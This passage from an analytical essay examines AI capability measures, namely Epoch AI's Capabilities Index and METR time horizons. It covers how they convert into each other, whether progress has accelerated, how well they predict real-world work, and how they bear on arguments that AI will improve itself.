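Readers of the essay's LessWrong version raised three objections. One was that taking the logarithm of the horizon solves the problem, because the trends then become straight lines. Lewis answered that this only changes how the trends are charted. The choice of axis can't settle the open question of whether ability grows in proportion to the horizon or to its logarithm.

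Another reader thought that the exact shape of a curve usually doesn't matter if every available measure is improving. This is a good defense of the claim that AI will eventually pass some level, but not of the claim that progress will explode, which depends entirely on the curve's shape. Another commenter cast some doubt on whether every measure is improving, saying that the grammar and vocabulary in AI writing have improved but the writing itself has not.

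The remaining objection is that the ECI and the time horizon agree closely, which suggests that they measure something real. Lewis accepts this as partial support for a general sense of "more capable". But two measures can rank models in the same order and still differ on the size of the gaps between them.

### Converting ECI points into hours

Ho and colleagues measured how close the agreement is. They took the models in METR's original data, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models the line accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). With the horizon in minutes, the result is

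horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is in the original units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes, whereas METR's original suite gave 138 minutes.

The horizon doubles when 3.69C rises by ln 2, so one doubling takes 0.693/3.69 ≈ 0.19 units of C. At about 24 ECI points per unit, that is roughly 4.5 points. Epoch AI gave a similar figure, about 5 points per doubling, when it launched the index.

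This conversion explains why charts of the two measures look so different. A steady rise in ECI points becomes exponential growth in hours, because each 4.5-point gain doubles the time horizon. Someone who finds the ECI chart reassuring and the METR chart alarming is mostly reacting to the different units on the vertical axis.

Because the conversion is exponential, an error of 0.1 units, a little over two ECI points, changes the converted horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which they converted into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30. But putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,920 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Getting 17 weeks requires putting in 4.5 and counting weeks of 168 hours. Either way, the formula extrapolates from models with horizons of a few hours at most to horizons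 hundreds of times as long.

The fit may also be less impressive than it looks. Newer models have higher capability estimates and longer horizons, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate. If release date alone accounted for 92% of the variation in each measure, and the remaining variation in one were unrelated to that in the other, the R² between the measures would still be 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85.

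Comparisons with single benchmarks do not rule out the possibility that capability estimates predict time horizons because both rise over time. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predicted horizons with an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Capability estimates did better than most of these benchmarks, but an average over many tests is smoother and would track release dates more closely. SWE-bench Verified, which uses real-world bugs, ought to resemble METR's tasks more than science questions do, yet it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. This may be noise, because so few models have both scores. A more telling test would compare models released within a few months of each other, so that release date does not help the prediction.

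### The measured trends

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, and Kwa and colleagues saw signs that they had been doubling faster since 2024, about every four months. In January 2026, using its new task suite, METR reported a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

Some of the extra speed comes from the change of suite, because the measured growth between the same two models is faster on the new one. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's on METR's original suite, or one doubling every 6.2 months, and about 61 times as long on the new suite, or one doubling every 4.9 months.

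Ho and colleagues measured progress on the ECI's underlying scale using only frontier models, meaning those that were the best available when released. Since 2023 the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year. By their conversion formula, this is 2.9 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every four months, although they give about five months in their main text. The rate does not depend much on any one benchmark. When they refitted the model 100 times, dropping random subsets of benchmarks, the median was 0.54 units a year. The rate depends more on the period, and fell to 0.42 when they included the sparse data from before 2023.

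They then let the trend change speed once and used the program to estimate the date. The estimate was April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. On the published scale, Epoch AI puts the rates at about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after. Its more recent estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted but has not increased further.

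The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The estimated date of the break is several months before these models became common, but an estimate based on a few frontier models could easily be off by that much.

### Real speed-up or changing tests

Lewis thinks the two measures that show an acceleration may share a fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. If the tests shifted towards the newest models' strengths, the index would overstate how fast those models pulled ahead. When Lewis reran Epoch AI's code, he found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones.

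METR's suite has a similar break between its shortest tasks, which take a person a few seconds and usually one step, and its longer ones, which string many steps together. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on about 36% of its attempts at a 20-step task. At 97% per step, it succeeds on about 54%. A small gain in per-step reliability therefore raises the score much more on long tasks than on short ones. Lewis notes that progress on the suite speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones.

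Lewis acknowledges that his evidence is thin in places. Slopes would also be steeper if old benchmarks were too easy to separate current models, and the formula is supposed to allow for differences in slope. WeirdML, a machine-learning test that did not change over the period, showed no acceleration, which fits his explanation, but it is only one test. Lewis has not run the obvious experiment, which is to refit the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. He expects that the speed-up would shrink only a little.

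Training for the tests is another possible cause of the faster trend. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with recent ones whose results they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a gap that could be due to chance. Between April 2024 and GPT-5's release, the faster trend added about 0.45 units more than the old trend would have. Even if the whole 0.12-unit gap had appeared after April 2024, it would account for only about a quarter of that extra gain.

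Ho and colleagues also tested how well their method would detect a future acceleration by simulating models whose capability suddenly began to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast in 2027. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise, and then looked for a change in slope. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect. The amount of noise mattered far more, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

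When there was no acceleration, the same program still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a real acceleration in some period and the program never misses one. In 100 such periods, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only two in five would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right. The April 2024 break did not trigger an alarm, since 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2.

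The simulation also cannot rule out Lewis's worry, because its benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. He thinks the real ones changed in kind at about the time progress seemed to speed up.

### Which claims about speed survive

Rescaling that preserves the order of scores can change the shape of a trend, but not the date when a model first passed a given level. If a model released in August 2025 is the first to pass some level, it is still the first after rescaling. The time the frontier took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's also stays the same, as does the number of months one developer is behind another. However, rescaling can change the result when a claim compares two different stretches of the scale.

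In Ho and colleagues' longer dataset, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0. Lewis calculates that the second gap is about 30 times the first when measured in hours of time horizon. Many people who used the models felt that the first jump was bigger, and the capability estimates could be rescaled, without changing the order of the models, to match that impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the size of the gaps is only a product of the formula.

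| Claim | Does it hold on every order-preserving scale? |
|---|---|
| Newer frontier models are more capable than older ones | Yes |
| The frontier took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yes |
| The time horizon doubles every four months | Yes as a claim about human working time, no as a claim about ability |
| GPT-5 was a bigger advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 was on GPT-3 | No |
| Capability is growing steadily, or exponentially | No |
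| Progress suddenly became nearly twice as fast in April 2024 | Mostly, if the change was really sudden |

The last row holds because a smooth rescaling stretches the scale by nearly the same factor just below a given level and just above it. If the frontier's speed suddenly jumps from 0.352 to 0.689, the rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the jump by the same number, and their ratio is still 1.95. So a smooth rescaling can create or remove a gradual acceleration, but not a sudden one. Explaining away a sudden break requires a measure with its own break at the same level, and Lewis's argument about the changing tests suggests a possible one. With so few frontier models, though, it is hard to tell from the data whether a change was sudden or spread over a year.

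This leaves two ways to state the growth premise. One is to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of capability, for example that they will be able to do a month-long software project by a certain year. Rescaling the measure does not affect such a prediction. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number. The other way is to claim an explosion in capability itself, which requires justifying the units as well as the trend.

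## How far the measures predict performance on other tasks and real work

A forecast that AI will manage a month-long software project by a certain year depends on an inference from METR's task suite to projects outside it, though not on the units of the scale. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of a person's work only if the work is in a domain where the model does about as well as on METR's tasks, is as self-contained and well specified as those tasks, and is for someone who will accept anything that passes an automatic check. Using the ECI requires a similar inference, from its 59 benchmarks to whatever the user cares about.

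Benchmark builders often leave such inferences untested, as *Measuring what Matters* found when it reviewed 445 benchmark articles.

### From software to other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores. Where a benchmark had results for separate tasks or for easy and hard subsets, METR fitted the usual curve. Where it had only one overall score, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, METR assumed that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method.

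| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models, March 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR's software tasks were not unusual among intellectual tasks, but a model that could do an hour of programming could do only about a minute of clicking through applications. Physical work can show a similar gap. A METR researcher estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

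Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the computer-use gap. The builders of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to them. Models have also improved since then, so the 2025 gap is probably out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. That is the company's own figure, and it can't be converted into a horizon without data on how long the tasks take people.

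Some of the human times behind these estimates are also weak. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on the questions, and for another, METR estimated how long a contestant ought to spend on each question. The nine benchmarks also provide little evidence about performance in most jobs. METR acknowledges that they mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

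The ECI has a milder version of the domain problem. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software engineering index the order reverses, with Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone choosing a model for programming would do better to use the software engineering index than the general score.

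### Where longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds for METR's suite, but not everywhere.

Video is an exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend puts its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, but this reflects the test more than the model's ability. A question about a long film may need only a few moments of it, so the number of steps doesn't grow with the film's length, and a person could also skip through the film to find the answer.

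SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price ought to be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, but it had no significant correlation with the success rate of OpenAI's o1. These jobs look much like the software tasks on which human time predicts difficulty well, and METR's researcher still doesn't know why the same relationship didn't appear here.

The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates do not fall as projects take humans longer, and if anything rise slightly. Current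 models cannot do some jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

If success does not depend on task length, the slope β in METR's formula is zero, and σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)) is 50% for every task, whatever the value of *h*. A model that succeeds on 16% of projects regardless of length could fit the curve only with a tiny slope and an extremely short horizon. The Center for AI Safety therefore reports the automation rate and no horizon.

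### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. Kwa and colleagues note that a program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what counts as a good result. They also note that no task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

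To see whether this matters, they counted how many of 16 "messiness" factors each longer task had, such as a novel situation or the need for real-time coordination. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower relative to what a task's length predicted.

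Messier tasks clearly tend to have lower success rates, and the work that people most want to forecast is messier than any task METR tested. Extrapolating the trend would put the success rate for a research paper with a messiness score of 12 about 70 percentage points below that for an average task of the same length. The size of that gap is unreliable, because the data stop at a score of 8 and messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in how far success departed from the prediction.

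METR's tasks require little of the context that software maintainers have, such as memory of past bugs, knowledge of where things are, and knowledge of whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a proper repair. If outside contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as they did on METR's own code, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

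It is unclear what very long horizons mean, because most projects that take months involve other people, and no task in METR's suite includes a conversation with a person. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone. METR's researcher says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite distinguishes the two.

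### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Automatic tests check whether code works. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and documented, and whether it will break something later. They receive proposed changes as pull requests, which they can accept, reject or send back.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original human author's tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. Its one-hour horizon would predict about 44% for tasks of that length, so by this standard the horizon predicted performance well.

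METR staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff guessed that these four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

This study had one model, a handful of pull requests, reviewers who did not work on the projects, and two projects with unusually strict standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixes most of these problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, covering 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR did not tell them which pull requests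 came from AI. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had only stylistic faults, and some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

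The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. This caution is fair, but inferring usable work from test scores is still doubtful, because the published scores also come from models working without feedback.

Requiring maintainers to accept the work, beyond its passing the tests, could shorten a time horizon a great deal. If maintainers reject a quarter of the work that passes the tests, whatever its length, a model needs a 67% pass rate to get half its work accepted. If the log-odds of passing fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the model reaches that rate at a bit under half its published horizon. If maintainers reject half, the model needs a 100% pass rate, which the curve never reaches, so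 the model has no 50% horizon. In practice, maintainers probably reject short pieces of work less often than long ones, but METR's studies do not measure this.

### Scores on paid work

Several benchmarks now use tasks that resemble paid work outside software. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest published time horizon, about 12 hours. The last column below shows the success rate that METR's curve would predict for a model with that horizon, assuming the same slope of 0.6 per doubling and treating every task as average in length.

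| Benchmark | Type of work | Average human time | Best score | Predicted from a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | 30% | 82% |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% | 61% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia freelance projects | 29 hours | 4% | 32% |

The prediction is far off for two of the three, and the two-hour tasks were much harder for AI than the seven-hour ones. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, gives a prediction of about 70% on APEX-Agents.

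This has causes other than a failure of the horizon. The makers of APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models and added irrelevant documents to its folders. The three benchmarks also have different scoring rules, and Brand and Burnham suspect that awkward software held the models back on at least two of them. But anyone who applies a horizon to real work will meet the same kinds of difference. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, mostly as help with isolated tasks. They think even a perfect score would not show that AI could do the whole job, because no client or manager in the benchmarks asks for changes halfway through.

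The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has since risen quickly, from 2.5% (6 projects) when the benchmark came out to 15.8% (38 projects) with Claude Fable 5 less than a year later. Some of the increase reflects a better set-up. The early models had an hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours and a second AI that criticised their drafts.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the AI judge on older models until it agreed with the human judges, at an automation rate of about 3%. On newer models, the AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables, an attractive picture of a bathroom, had come from an image generator instead of the 3D model that the client wanted. Spotting this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, a kind of computer use that AI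 models are still bad at. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores did not reliably measure how much work each model could do.

Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, which means they met about two-thirds of the requirements, not that they finished two-thirds of the tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Epoch AI publishes the ECI, so it has no obvious motive to make the index look less useful than it is.

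### Delegating tasks shorter than the horizon

A 12-hour horizon does not imply that a model can take over every task of less than 12 hours, even among tasks just like METR's.

Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, a model succeeds with probability *p*, and briefing the model and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the person has to start again after a failure, delegating takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a four-hour task with a 50% chance of success, briefing and checking have to take less than two hours. Checking a short program with good tests might take five minutes, but checking a legal argument could take as long as writing it.

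The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failure. Where nobody can easily check the work, or where mistakes do serious damage, the model has to be right nearly every time, and METR's researcher says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. On a curve that falls by 0.6 per doubling of task length, 98% is about six and a half doublings below the 50% point, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% becomes eight minutes at 98%. METR has far too few tasks to test the curve at that level, so the eight-minute figure is only an illustration.

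Doubling a model's time horizon does not necessarily halve the human work. The stronger model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each may take longer to fix.

People can manage a model's failures if they know where to expect them. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictability matters more than average reliability. It compares a benchmark score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of attempts, which is much less useful than knowing that the jumper can clear two metres. Time horizons are meant to show how difficult a task a model can do, but outside software, the hours a task takes are often a poor measure of its difficulty.

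Prunty and colleagues propose measuring 18 separate abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people, instead of using a single measure. They estimated these abilities for six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each one mattered in their work. Scores varied more between abilities than between model families, which is a reason to doubt that an employer could use any single number to decide what to delegate. Their own scores are relative, though, and they recommend using them to choose which tasks to try out first, not to replace the trials.

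### From more code to more software

Even work that AI does well may add little to the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with others who were similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

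| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

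Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the code that arrives and *H* is the human effort spent on it. Both start at 1, so *Y* is 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.24. With an unlimited supply of code, it would reach only 1.26.

The effect on users is smaller still. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. The study doesn't measure quality directly and leaves out software that companies write for themselves. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the rise in coding may reflect developers who were about to start a large project, although the researchers found no such effect when they ran the same analysis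 on tools without AI.

Other field studies disagree about the size of the gain. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. The best models at the time solved 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Demirer and colleagues cite other studies with gains of 35–40%. The tools have improved a lot since the trial, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to today's models. But the trial shows that a benchmark score can badly mispredict how AI tools affect real work.

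### Whether the trends carry over when the levels do not

METR defends the measure by arguing that its trend matters more than its level. If AI is always 50 times worse at some kind of work, it will still reach any given horizon on that work, but later. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, is eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

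By the same arithmetic, a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 3.4 years. At the faster pace of one doubling every four months, it is just under two years, which is about how far behind METR found computer use to be. So a measure can be wrong about the level of capability and still be useful, provided that the growth rates agree.

Some evidence suggests that the measures predict performance on other tasks. Computer-use horizons grew about as fast as those for intellectual tasks. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks of under an hour into messier and tidier halves, and success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both between January 2023 and May 2025. Horizons grew faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's suite, though Kwa and colleagues think this is because the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified's easiest problems were too low.

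But "similar" rates can produce very different horizons. METR's range for intellectual tasks is one doubling every two to six months. Over two years, a two-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 4,000, and a six-month one multiplies it by 16. Self-driving's 20-month doubling time would multiply it by about 2.3. Equal gains in percentage points are also weak evidence of equal growth in horizons, because the same 40-point gain can correspond to different distances along an S-shaped curve.

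The rate at which maintainers accept models' work may be rising more slowly than the models' test scores. In METR's study of maintainers, the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate was catching up with the pass rate. METR calls the results weak evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly, and they are also too noisy to show that the two trends are equal.

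The larger weakness in the defence is the choice of domains. Benchmarks need tasks that are cheap to run and score, and those are also the easiest to train on. METR adds that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out fields where progress is slow. It has data on very few domains with short horizons, so it can't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. It also expects the date when AI could automate a whole field to depend on the last skills AI acquires. It is reasonable to assume that the trend measured on software that a program can check will continue on similar work, but there is hardly any trend to extend for management, nursing or negotiation.

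## Using the measures in the claim that AI will improve itself

The growth premise requires AI to be good at the work that improves AI, not at management or nursing. That work is mostly writing software and running experiments, so it is fairly close to METR's tasks. Chalmers's version of the growth argument, which avoids the word "intelligence", makes this requirement explicit.

### Abilities that increase themselves

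Chalmers's version uses two abilities. The first, *G*, is self-amplifying: systems with more *G* are better at building systems with *G*, in at least the same proportion. The second, *H*, is an ability people care about, such as doing science or taking over the world, and a large enough gain in *G* always brings some gain in *H*. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, both abilities will explode unless a disaster, a lack of resources or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as *G* and some kind of reasoning as *H*. Because the argument treats the two abilities separately, the link between them is a premise that needs its own evidence.

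Write G(x) for how much of the ability system *x* has, and G′(x) for the most that any system built by *x* could have. *G* is self-amplifying if people can build something with more *G* than themselves and if, for any two later systems *a* and *b*, with *a* the better one,

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

This is a form of the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers first states for intelligence and calls the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose people have a *G* of 100 and can build a machine with 110. The machine has 1.1 times as much *G* as its builders, so it can build one with at least 121, which can build one with at least 133. The 49th machine has more than 100 times as much *G* as people do.

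If returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, no machine ever gets more than about 21% above the human level. But the thesis only has to hold until machines reach whatever level matters.

### The ECI and the time horizon as *G*

Using the ECI as *G* raises a technical problem, because the proportionality thesis compares ratios and the ECI has no true zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as e^ECI, so that equal ratios of capability correspond to equal gains in ECI points. Under this definition, the thesis means that a model that scores five points above its builder can build a successor that scores at least five points above the model itself.

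The time horizon has a true zero, so it can go directly into the formula. If a model with a 12-hour horizon can build one with a 24-hour horizon, the thesis requires that the second model can build one with a horizon of at least 48 hours. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, so the ECI and time-horizon versions of the thesis require nearly the same thing.

Published scores can't show whether either version is true. They record each model's *G*, whereas the thesis is about *G′*, the best model it could build. People and AI tools build new models together, with more computing power each year, so rising scores don't show how much any one model contributed to the next.

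The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation took as long as the last, the ECI would rise in a straight line and the horizon would double at a constant rate. Both have roughly followed this pattern while people did most of the work. Chalmers bases the speed on a separate assumption that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains.

### Thorstad's objection

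The best-known evidence for the proportionality thesis is an example about Alan Turing. Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement.

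He also finds an equivocation in it between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design ability. The example still fails if the thesis is restated in terms of design ability alone, because Turing's machines could not design anything, and the gap in design ability between him and an average person was arguably not small. The same worry applies to the ECI, since a model could score higher without being better at AI research.

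Thorstad's more general objection is that growth of this kind rarely lasts. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems get harder no matter who works on them. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated and the rest stays the same, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.

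He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings, and he challenges defenders of the singularity to supply a plausible metric that grows exponentially. The time horizon is an obvious candidate. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the horizon has roughly kept pace with it. The ECI, however, fits his claim of linear gains, because it rises by a fixed number of points each time computing power doubles. Whether he is right therefore depends on the choice of units, and neither measure shows that a gain in capability brings a proportionate gain in the ability to build AI.

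A better reply is that progress can continue while research productivity falls, if research effort grows enough. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling despite the 18-fold decline in productivity because the industry put in far more effort. With AI, the technology itself would supply some of the extra effort. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, which researchers can try to measure.

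### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort finds better algorithms. They measure algorithms by efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

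The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- **Return to research.** This is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimate is 1. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
- **Effort per ECI point.** This is how much research effort rises when models gain one point. Nobody has measured it directly.
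- **ECI points per gain in efficiency.** The estimate is 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling. It comes from the relationship between the ECI and training compute, and it assumes that better algorithms are worth as much as more computing power.

If the product is above 1, progress in algorithms speeds up by itself, even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. By their estimates, it happens only if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

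They then roughly estimate the missing number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers was inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have required research effort to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points.

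At 9% per point, the loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. Suppose a new idea doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 ECI points. Those points add enough research effort to produce roughly 2.6 more in the long run, which produce roughly 1.5 more, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero, and they total about 11 points, more than twice the idea's direct effect. These are the diminishing returns that would defeat the proportionality thesis.

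The ECI's units do not affect this result. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, the same efficiency gain would add ten times as many points, but each point would add a tenth as much effort, so the product would stay the same. The loop begins and ends with algorithmic efficiency, which is a ratio of amounts of computing power and has a true zero. The growth premise can therefore avoid the rescaling problem if it is about efficiency rather than capability itself.

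The 9% figure is much less certain than the threshold calculation makes it look. It is probably too high as an average, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also depends on experiments. If human work counts for a third of research effort, as one estimate of researchers' share of training costs suggests, quadrupling researchers' productivity raises effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

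However, the recent rate could be much higher than the average. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

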